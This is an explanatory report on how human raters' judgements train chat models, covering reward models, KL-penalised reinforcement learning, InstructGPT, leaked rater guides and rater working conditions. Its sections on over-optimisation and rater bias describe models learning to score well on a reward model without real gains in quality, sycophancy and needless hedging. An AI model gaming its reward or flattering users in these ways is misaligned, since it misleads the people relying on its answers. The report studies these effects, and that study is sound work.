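# How Paid Raters' Feedback Shapes a Chat Model's Answers

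## How do raters' judgements turn a text predictor into a chat model?

A chat model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a computer system that answers written requests in ordinary language. Developers make one in two phases. In the first, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained to answer requests. The second phase, post-training, covers everything after that, and much of it relies on human judgement. Developers pay people to write answers, compare them or score them. Papers call these people annotators, labellers, contractors or AI trainers. This report calls all of them raters. A lay rater has no professional knowledge of the topic being judged, while a domain expert has professional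 or research-level knowledge of it.

Much of what users notice in a chat model's answers comes from post-training, which uses raters' judgements at several points. A few lines of mathematics describe the core of the mechanism and show how a mild preference among a small group of raters can affect a very large number of conversations.

### What a base model does with a question

On the web, a question is often followed by something other than an answer. It may appear in a quiz, with options below it, or in a list of similar questions. A base model has learned all these patterns and reproduces them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give an example from GPT-3, an OpenAI base model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They showed it a short program and asked what one of its lists was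 for. GPT-3 continued with four multiple-choice options. After post-training, the same model explained in a paragraph what the list does, though not quite correctly. The researchers add that GPT-3 answers this question about half the time. So the model could already answer before it was trained on raters' feedback, but it also produced other kinds of continuations.

Later base models do much the same. The teaching material *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the model answers George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona in the same sentence. According to the same material, base models are becoming more flexible because of better data mixtures and midtraining, an extra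 stage between pretraining and post-training.

Another reason to expect newer base models to sound more like assistants is that the web text they learn from includes some chatbot answers. People have pasted these answers into forums, articles and code repositories since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A recent base model has therefore already learned from text in the style that raters rewarded in earlier models, though it is hard to say how much this affects the way it writes.

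### Demonstrations and comparisons

The most direct remedy is to train the model on examples of good answers. Raters write these answers to sample prompts, and developers continue training the model on them with the same next-token objective as before. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and after it the model answers questions far more reliably. But good answers take a long time to write, and the examples don't show which of two acceptable answers people would prefer.

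In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook (current to 2026), Lambert says a core intuition of the field is that both people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. This is the reason for the preference comparison, in which a rater sees two or more answers to one prompt and marks the best.

*Training Pipeline*, a page of course notes from Calvin University, gives a made-up example in which the prompt asks for the capital of France. The model produces four continuations: a list of quiz options, a string of further questions about capitals, the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and the single word "Paris". The rater picks the full sentence. Because the single word is also correct, preferring the sentence to it is purely a matter of taste, and the training cannot separate that preference from the rater's rejection of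 the quiz options. Lambert points out that the chosen answer may even be wrong, since a rater who sees only wrong answers marks the least bad one.

### The reward model

The next stage, reinforcement learning, needs a score for every answer the model tries, often hundreds of thousands of them, which is too many for any team of raters to score. Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers the raters would prefer. They usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which outputs probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single number r for a whole answer.

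The link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians originally devised for ranking items from pairwise contests:

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. The gap is also the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers answer 1.

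To fit the scores, developers minimise this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The loss is about 0.11 if the reward model gave the rater's choice a 90% probability, and 2.3 if it gave 10%. Training adjusts the network until it rarely gives the rater's choice such a low probability.

A score of this kind is a coarse measure of popularity. If 60% of comparisons favour one answer over another, the loss is lowest when the gap between their scores is ln(0.6/0.4). The gap is the same whether six raters in ten firmly like the first answer and four firmly dislike it, or all ten are nearly indifferent and lean slightly towards it. The reward model gives each answer only one number, so it cannot record the difference.

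### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chat model writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. The usual algorithm in the early work was proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. Left alone, this process would push the model towards whatever text the reward model happens to score highest, however odd. So developers subtract a cost for moving away from the model as it was before this stage. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximise is the average of

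r(x, y) − β · log( new probability of y / old probability of y )

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Increasing it keeps the model closer to where it started and gives the reward less influence.

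This objective has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. The objective can be rearranged as β·log Z minus β times the divergence between the model and the distribution on the right-hand side. The first term does not depend on the model, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when the model matches that distribution.

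Suppose the model at first gives each of the two correct answers about France, the single word and the full sentence, half the time, and 60% of raters prefer the sentence. The reward gap is then ln 1.5, or about 0.405. The formula multiplies the odds of the sentence by exp(0.405/β), which is 1.5^(1/β).

| Strength of the KL penalty, β | Odds for the full sentence | Its share of the answers |
|---|---|---|
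| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

At β = 1, the model's answers split in the same proportion as the raters' preferences. Any lower value exaggerates the split, and at β = 0.1 the model almost never gives the one-word answer, although four in ten raters preferred it. A mild shared preference has become a near-uniform habit, even though nobody decided that it should and no individual rater need have felt strongly.

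In this formula, training multiplies the probabilities that the model already gives to answers, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. But the multiplier can be so large that training may seem to have added answers the old model couldn't give. For example, the old model might give an answer once in 10,000 attempts, with a reward one point above that of every other answer (a lead that means 73% of raters would prefer it). At β = 0.1, its odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, and it becomes roughly 69% of the model's output.

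These figures describe where ideal training would end. Real runs stop earlier, and a network cannot set the probability of each answer separately, because a change made for one prompt also affects the answers to others. The table is therefore a better guide to which way training pushes the probabilities, and roughly how far, than to the behaviour of any particular product.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, rearranges the solution above to show that an answer's reward equals β·log(new probability / old probability) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. The probabilities can then replace the rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula, so developers can train the chat model directly on the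 comparisons, with an ordinary loss and no reinforcement learning. The paper reports results as good as PPO's or better, with very little tuning. Because the optimum is the same, the lesson of the 60/40 example still applies.

### InstructGPT, the first documented case

Researchers had already used this sequence on narrower tasks such as summarising. OpenAI's InstructGPT was the first documented case of a company applying the whole sequence to a general-purpose product. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that the InstructGPT models had become the default on OpenAI's commercial interface. The models are long obsolete, but few later developers have described their raters and data in as much detail.

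Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. Candidates first took a screening test, which partly measured how often they agreed with the researchers when ranking answers and flagging sensitive text. The soft cutoff was 75% agreement, so some of the contractors' shared taste came from how they were selected. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Most had a university degree and none had a doctorate.

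The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts. They had also written most of the prompts, and many reused another prompt's instruction with different examples, so the set was less varied than its size suggests. For the reward model, they ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, four fifths of which came from OpenAI's customers. They ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs to compare. The reinforcement learning used another 31,000 customer prompts, without human ratings, and set β to 0.02.

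The customers' prompts in the comparison set fell into these types:

| Type of prompt | Share |
|---|---|
| Generation (stories, adverts, emails) | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarising | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Question answering from a given text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |

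Requests for generation and brainstorming make up 57% of the data. These have no single right answer, so raters had to rely on their instructions and their own judgement. The researchers instructed contractors producing training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but reversed this order for the final evaluation. They acknowledge that the priorities in training and testing differed.

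Two contractors who produced the training data gave the same verdict on the same answers 72.6% of the time. In a separate group from the same vendors, who had taken no screening test and contributed no training data, the rate was 77.3%. The researchers call these rates quite high for such a complex task. Both are close to the 73% agreement between researchers in earlier work on summaries. Still, two training contractors disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, and most comparisons had only one rater because of cost. The reward model predicted the choices of raters from its own training groups 72.4% of the time and those of an unseen group 69.6% of the time. The small difference suggests that the model had learned preferences shared across this workforce, not merely the quirks of individuals.

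Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Part of that gap arose because GPT-3 sometimes failed to answer the request. When the researchers put worked examples before GPT-3's prompt to guide it, the figure fell to 71%. That is still a large margin, so the comparisons had taught InstructGPT more than the format of an answer. Raters who had not produced any of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

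InstructGPT also made up facts less often than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only what is in a supplied text, such as summaries, it added made-up content 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The evidence that it is more truthful in general is weaker. In the paper's introduction, the researchers report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the results section, they describe the gain by human evaluation as small but significant, and in the acknowledgements they thank two colleagues for pointing out that the automatic metrics had overstated it.

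Training the largest InstructGPT with reinforcement learning took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, against 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. OpenAI suggested that the procedure "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had. This fits both the formula and the fact that GPT-3 answered the programming question half the time.

Performance also fell on some tests. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on four public benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP also requires some arithmetic. The translation test is from French to English, and HellaSwag tests the ability to choose the most plausible continuation of a short text. Higher scores are better on all four.

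| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax. To reduce it, they kept training on some of the original pretraining text during the reinforcement learning, and the released InstructGPT models were trained this way. This recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation but little on DROP, where the model trained on demonstrations alone had already dropped almost as far. Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not restore the reading scores in tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even with a β of 2, a hundred times the default.

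One failure the researchers list is much like the 60/40 example. When asked what happens if one fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody can accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. The researchers suspect that this happened partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, so raters favoured answers that hedged and the reward model learned that preference. Hedging is sensible on difficult questions, but the model also hedged on easy ones, so its confidence did not match how often it was right. This mismatch is called poor calibration.

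### Over-optimisation

The pumpkin answer points to a general weakness of reward models. A reward model approximates raters' judgements, which themselves only approximate real quality, and it is accurate only for answers similar to those in the comparisons it was trained on. If training pushes its score high enough, the chat model starts to produce answers that score well for reasons other than quality. Over-optimisation is the part of training in which the reward model's score still rises but real quality no longer does. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which true reward must fall.

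Measuring the effect with real people would take a huge number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chat model against one of these smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

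The gold score rose, levelled off and fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)
- best-of-n sampling, where one draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score: d · (a − b · d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. In the second case, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it on new data up to n = 60,000, so it predicted results it had not been fitted to.

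Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the attainable quality, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger chat model did not over-optimise more. The researchers also considered whether random error in the reward model could explain the decline. Under simple assumptions about the error, it makes the true gain smaller than the gain in the reward model's score, but the true gain stays positive. The decline must therefore have a more systematic cause, such as features that correlate with quality in ordinary answers but not in extreme ones.

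Gao and colleagues found, a little surprisingly, that in their set-up the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, not on whether a KL penalty had slowed it down. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping training early. Ouyang and colleagues had found that human ratings were best with β around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. The two findings are compatible if a run of fixed length goes past the peak score with no penalty and never gets near it with a very heavy one. Gao and colleagues warn, however, that their result may be sensitive to training settings.

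Overoptimization also occurs in methods that have no explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines DPO and similar methods, using the judgements of GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, as a stand-in for true quality. Quality again rose and then declined, and the curve from the reinforcement-learning case fitted the results well. Both studies used a model in place of human judges, so the shape of the curve is better established than the point at which real users would start to notice the decline.

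As training changes the chat model, developers have raters compare its new answers and retrain the reward model on those comparisons. Lambert cites Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model, for which data was collected in 14 rounds. He says that contracts for this work now run for about six weeks with weekly deliveries, and that a small one costs around half a million dollars. He adds that developers discard a good share of the early batches.

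### What now shares the work with human ratings

That expense is one reason developers have looked for other sources of judgement. Most of these sources fit the same training method and change only where r, or the verdict on a pair, comes from.

AI feedback means comparisons or scores that a model makes in place of a human rater. The rest of the process stays the same. The judging model has usually been through post-training itself, so human preferences can still indirectly influence the model being trained.

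A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. For a question about a medicine, a rubric might give two points for naming a dangerous interaction and one for stating the maximum dose. A person or a model checks each item, and the total becomes the reward. With a rubric, much of the judgement happens when someone writes the list rather than when the answer is rated.

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test for a program or a known numerical answer in mathematics. Similar checks can produce comparisons. Lambert describes pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one, or asking for a short poem about a goldfish twice, once with the condition that every sentence start with the letter g and once without it. The developer labels the first poem as preferred and the second as rejected, and no rater has to read either.

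The formula for the optimum shows the limits of such checks. If every answer that passes gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0, passing answers become much more likely relative to failing ones. But all passing answers get the same multiplier, so their probabilities relative to one another don't change. Ideal training on such a check therefore doesn't favor curt correct solutions over chatty ones, or those that flatter the user over those that don't. Something else has to settle those matters, and human or AI preferences are the obvious candidates, though they have their own biases. According to Lambert, these include wordiness and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

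Leading developers keep largely secret how they divide the work between people and AI, and Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. He says that professional workforces still generate the datasets for the most popular models, and that paid workers now also write prompts and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Many teams new to RLHF skip human comparisons and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. Lambert expects the share of AI feedback to grow. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose makers have published all of its human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it.

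## Who rates the answers of deployed models, and what are they told to reward?

The InstructGPT paper describes the roughly 40 contractors who worked on that research project. Today thousands of people rate answers for commercial chat models, but developers publish little about how they organise this work. Outsiders know about it mostly from leaked guides, job adverts, surveys of workers and companies' short statements to reporters.

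### One task in Project Lily

The most detailed recent account is *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), which describes how OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Cox, a reporter for the news site 404 Media, saw the programme's instruction guides, Slack channels, rating system and real prompts.

A rater opens a dashboard, picks a task and reads a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. The dashboard omits the username but sometimes shows a "user memories summary" above the prompt, which covers what the person has used ChatGPT for before and, in some cases, where they live. The rater sums up what the user wants in one sentence before turning to the candidate answers. There are four, according to Clubic's *Oui, il y a vraiment des humains chez OpenAI*, a French article on the same leak. The rater must note at least three ways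 the answers match or depart from the model's intended behaviour, then score each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and justify the scores in writing.

Besides keeping raters attentive, the one-sentence summaries probably help explain disagreements about the answers, which often arise when two people read a request differently. The scores can also show that all four answers are bad, because a rater can give each one a 1, whereas a preference comparison would still produce a winner. Developers can also turn four scores into as many as six pairwise comparisons, or fewer if there are ties. The reporting leaves open what OpenAI does with the scores. The documents also don't name the model in training, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*.

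Raters probably see a lot of personal ChatGPT conversations and comparatively little work from inside companies. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the setting that makes a chat eligible for review is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans and off by default for Enterprise, Business and Education accounts.

OpenAI told Cox that conversations first pass through a version of Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information, but the company acknowledges on its web page that the filter can miss things. Raters are supposed to escalate any task that contains personal information or raises safety concerns. OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked where it had told users that people might read their chats, though it pointed to a help page after publication. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve Claude, and said that it removes account identifiers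 first. Reports differ on whose chats are reviewed. The Next Web's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026) refers to users who switch a setting on, while Clubic reports that everyone is included except those who have switched it off.

Both companies have confirmed that people read real conversations. Details of the task are available only for OpenAI, and they come from the leaked documents. The other outlets mostly retell Cox's article, so their agreement with it is not independent confirmation.

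### What the guides reward and penalise

One of the guides defines an excellent response as one that reflects an understanding of what the user wants, gives accurate help, and has a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* says that raters penalise "AI-speak" (the formulaic wording people associate with chatbots), a patronising tone, too many emojis and sycophancy. Raters also mark down answers in which ChatGPT claims to have a human life, such as "as a chef, I like to" or "I know what that's like", but they accept "I found some information".

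Several of these criteria conflict. The guides call for warmth but also, according to IBTimes Australia, for more restrained, professional language. A grieving ChatGPT user may find restraint cold, and a rater has to decide how much sympathy is appropriate without letting the model claim to know the feeling. One rater told Cox that the guidelines change often and sometimes contradict each other. If so, the training data contains ratings made under different rules, and a reward model trained on all of them will tend towards an average that matches no version of the guide.

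The definition of an excellent response includes factual accuracy, but Tom's Hardware reports that Project Lily's raters don't grade facts beyond flagging obvious mistakes, and infers that at least one other team grades them. According to Clubic, raters take extra care with medical, legal or financial answers that give no sources. A lay rater can quickly see whether an answer cites a source, but checking that the source supports the claim takes longer and may require training. Unless someone else does that checking, this rule rewards citations more reliably than accuracy.

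### How company policy enters through the guides

In much of Project Lily, raters are supposed to judge answers by a shared standard rather than their own tastes, so RLHF there is not a poll of what people like. For example, raters are supposed to mark down an answer that overuses emojis, whether they love emojis or dislike them.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, offers a useful way to think about this. He asks why a developer should pay attention to a rater's verdict at all, and finds that there are three possible reasons, which developers rarely separate:

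- **Extension.** The rater applies the designers' own judgement to cases they have no time to look at. If the designers disagree with a verdict, they can simply overrule it.
- **Evidence.** The rater knows something the designers don't, such as whether a dosage is right or what a community finds offensive. Ignoring the verdict would then be irrational.
- **Authority.** The raters represent the public, and their verdict counts because of who they are, even if the designers think it mistaken.

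Each reason calls for a different kind of workforce. For extension, a company should hire people who reproduce its judgements, and it can test them against answers that its own staff have labelled. InstructGPT's screening test did something similar by measuring candidates' agreement with the researchers. For evidence about facts, the company needs people with relevant knowledge. For authority, it needs a random or representative sample of the population, and disagreement among these raters doesn't mean they did bad work, since the population disagrees too.

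When Lily raters mark where an answer matches intended behaviour, their role is almost purely extension. The task is close to Coyne's own sample question for that role, "Which best fits company policy?" A few hundred contractors working from a company's guide have no obvious claim to represent 900 million users, and nothing in the reporting suggests that OpenAI treats them as representatives. But the raters also supply some evidence, for instance about whether a sentence reads naturally. Coyne recommends that developers split rating into separate dimensions and choose raters, instructions and checks to suit each one. That seems right here, because the task puts emojis and unsourced legal advice on the same seven-point scale.

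A written rule for raters can strongly affect a model's answers. Suppose that without a rule, raters would split evenly between an answer with emojis and the same answer without them, and that the rule brings 90% of them to prefer the plain version. The gap between the reward model's scores for the two versions is then ln 9, or about 2.2. If the model started out giving each version half the time, ideal training at β = 1 would bring the plain version to 90% of answers, and at β = 0.5 to about 99%. An instruction pushes all raters in the same direction, whereas their individual quirks partly cancel out across a large workforce. InstructGPT's hedged answer about the pumpkin may be an early case of such a rule going further than intended.

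Developers know that their guides don't cover everything. In the May 2024 edition of the Model Spec, its published policy on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) acknowledged that its objectives show which of two actions to prefer only in clear-cut cases. It added rules for high-stakes matters and guidance on common conflicts between objectives. Where there is no guidance, raters rely on their own taste. With "appropriately warm", for example, the company has decided that warmth is desirable but left the rater to judge the amount.

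Developers can also apply policy to a model without using raters. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of direct instructions to the model, including a chain of command for instructions that conflict. A developer can give such text to a judging model as easily as to a contractor. When ChatGPT avoids a certain phrase, its users can't tell whether raters disliked the phrase, raters followed a guide that told them to mark it down, or another model applied the rule.

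### Raters who use AI, and one who chose at random

All this assumes that raters read the answers and follow the guide. Eight days after the first article, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that some do not. He spoke to three contractors on various OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to one internal document. All three said the rules forbid raters to use AI for the work, and two said people had lost their jobs for it. One of the three admitted using AI and showed what they presented as a termination letter, in which the employer cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

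Some contractors check the work of others. According to one of the documents, they may not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, or use AI tools themselves, including Grammarly and machine translation. They look for repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They don't tell suspected raters their reasons, so that raters don't learn what to hide. Mercor, a company that supplies and pays many of these contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

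These checks work best on written comments. A rater who asks a chatbot which answer is best, copies the scores and writes the justification in their own words leaves much less evidence. The dismissals therefore show that the practice exists and that companies act on it, but not how common it is. One contractor's impression was that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught".

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. The contractor claimed to have kept getting work, but doubted that the sabotage made much difference because hundreds of others were rating too. Cox does not say that this person worked for OpenAI. The account is anonymous and hard to check, and someone who boasts of sabotage may exaggerate.

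For common kinds of prompt, a rough calculation supports that doubt. Take a pair of answers where 80% of careful raters prefer the better one, and suppose that one rater in ten misbehaves:

| What one rater in ten does | Share of verdicts for the better answer | Gap between the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rates carefully, like the rest | 80% | 1.39 |
| Chooses at random | 77% | 1.21 |
| Always goes against their own judgement | 74% | 1.05 |

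Raters who choose at random shrink the gap between the answers' reward scores but don't change their order. Raters who deliberately pick the worse answer would have to make up more than half the workforce to reverse it. Shrinking the gap has much the same effect as slightly strengthening the KL penalty. But this holds only when raters have compared many similar answers. On an unusual topic, where the reward model has only a handful of comparisons to learn from, one careless rater could determine which answer it scores higher.

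Raters who rely on a chatbot pose a different problem, because their errors are not random. Suppose careful raters are evenly split between a long answer and a short one, and one rater in ten follows a chatbot that always favours the long one. The long answer then wins 55% of comparisons, a reward gap of only 0.2. But if the model starts out giving the two answers equally often, ideal training at β = 0.1 would raise the long answer's share to 88%. A small shared bias can therefore matter more than a larger amount of carelessness. A developer who pays for human judgement may also be getting AI feedback without knowing it, and so can't correct for the chatbot's biases.

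### Specialist prompts and the Gemini change

In December 2024 the news site TechCrunch reported that contractors rating answers from Google's Gemini could no longer skip prompts because they lacked the expertise to judge them. The contractors worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gives the old and new wording of the internal guidance. Contractors were previously supposed to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new guidance they "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge", but should rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked expertise. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required special consent forms.

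One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better suited to it. Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help measure how well its systems work. Android Authority largely accepted this explanation in *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), but doubted that a sceptical public would.

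Google's defence is partly sound, because someone who knows no chemistry can still see that a table is broken or that an answer ignores half the question. In Coyne's terms, the rater can extend the company's judgement about format even where they have no evidence about the facts. But if the form ends in a single overall score, that score combines format and accuracy, so a fluent, well-formatted answer may do well even though the rater skipped its chemistry. The note about missing expertise helps only if Google uses it to discount or reroute the rating, and the company's statement did not cover that.

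The phrase "do not directly impact" also doesn't rule out an indirect effect. Ratings that only measure quality never enter a reward model, but if a company uses them to choose between two versions of a model, raters' preferences still influence the answers users get. Both articles date from December 2024, so they don't show what Google tells its raters now.

### Generalists, specialists and pay

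Another solution is to hire people who understand the prompt. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* reports that AI companies are looking for doctors, litigators, air traffic controllers, musicians and improv actors. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says that developers especially want deep expertise and that his company hires people ranging from chess champions to wine hobbyists. A manager at Handshake, another hiring platform, says the demand exists because models have already been trained on much of the available data and now need more fine-tuning.

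Mercor says that the AI training jobs it recruits for pay $105 an hour on average. A generalist who checks AI search results for errors gets $50, and someone with expertise in psychiatry can get up to $350. According to its listing, the psychiatry job involves designing clinical scenarios and evaluating answers against evidence-based standards, which is more than choosing between answers. These pay rates don't show whether specialists judge answers better than generalists do, or by how much.

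Project Lily seems to be generalist work. A contractor in North America, who called the job "very rote", told Cox that it pays more than $50 an hour, which Tom's Hardware considers high for such work. The recruitment firm Crossing Hurdles finds some of the raters, and Mercor pays them. Hundreds of people still score tone and style at OpenAI, so specialists have not replaced generalists there.

Many workers earn far less. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study from the Communications Workers of America, combines a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 interviews. The group TechEquity carried it out with the Alphabet Workers Union, the part of this American union that organises workers at Google's parent company. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Mercor's top rate for psychiatry is more than 23 times that hourly wage. The comparison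 is loose because Mercor's figure is an advertised maximum, while the survey's is a median that workers reported. The survey also extends beyond chat models, and one worker quoted in the study rates search results for Google. A union also has an interest in the findings. Still, the survey covered conditions that plausibly affect the quality of ratings.

Of the respondents, 87% said they regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training. Many tasks come with an estimated completion time, and more than half of the workers given such estimates felt the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately. Someone in a hurry will judge by what is quick to see, such as length, layout and a confident tone, and will check fewer claims. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks.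 This gives people a reason to accept any task that appears, including a prompt they are not qualified to judge.

The survey did not measure the accuracy of ratings, so it can only be inferred, though fairly safely, that poor conditions lead to poor data. Higher pay doesn't remove all of these problems. The Lily contractor earned more than three times the survey's median wage and still complained of shifting and contradictory rules.

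### What companies do not disclose

The biggest gap in public knowledge is how much each kind of feedback influences a model. A current model may learn from lay raters' scores, specialists' rubrics, AI feedback and verifiable rewards, and leading developers don't publish the proportions. Even the number of ratings of each kind wouldn't be enough to determine their influence, which also depends on how the developer scales the different rewards, how many training prompts each one covers, and how strong the KL penalty is. A thousand comparisons by physicians could affect medical answers more than a million ratings for tone do, or they could have almost no effect.

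Leaked guides are therefore good evidence of how a company wants its model to change, but poor evidence of how much it changes. To judge that, outsiders would also need to know how many people rate each answer, how often they agree, and how many ratings the developer throws away. Coyne finds that even where technical reports describe such design choices, the reasons for them are often partial, implicit or missing. Workers can't easily provide this information because, according to CBS News, job postings typically leave out the AI developer's name, and people who take the jobs have to sign non-disclosure agreements.

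## Does rating add knowledge or bring out what the model already has?

Outsiders can't see how much each kind of feedback goes into a commercial model, but they can measure much of post-training's overall effect. Meta and several other developers have released base models along with the chat models built from them, so anyone can give both the same question. Researchers have used these pairs to test whether a chat model has any knowledge that its base model lacks.

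### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which of the many formats it has seen to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough to teach the format. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, an early Meta base model, on 1,000 demonstrations, without using any ratings. They took 750 demonstrations from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

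Crowd workers then compared the answers of the resulting model, LIMA, with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The workers also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model trained on 52,000 demonstrations.

That last comparison is the cleanest because both models started from the same base model. DaVinci003 had a different one, so its loss doesn't show how much ratings add. A bigger problem is that all these results measure preference. Someone who likes LIMA's travel itinerary has confirmed that the format is right, but format is already easy to teach, according to the hypothesis.

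### Comparing the two models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the change more directly. They had a chat model write answers, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's choice. Across 1,000 questions, that token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly words such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", and the two models differed most near the start of an answer. In an answer about Chihuahuas, the models mostly agreed on the tokens for the breed's name, weight and length.

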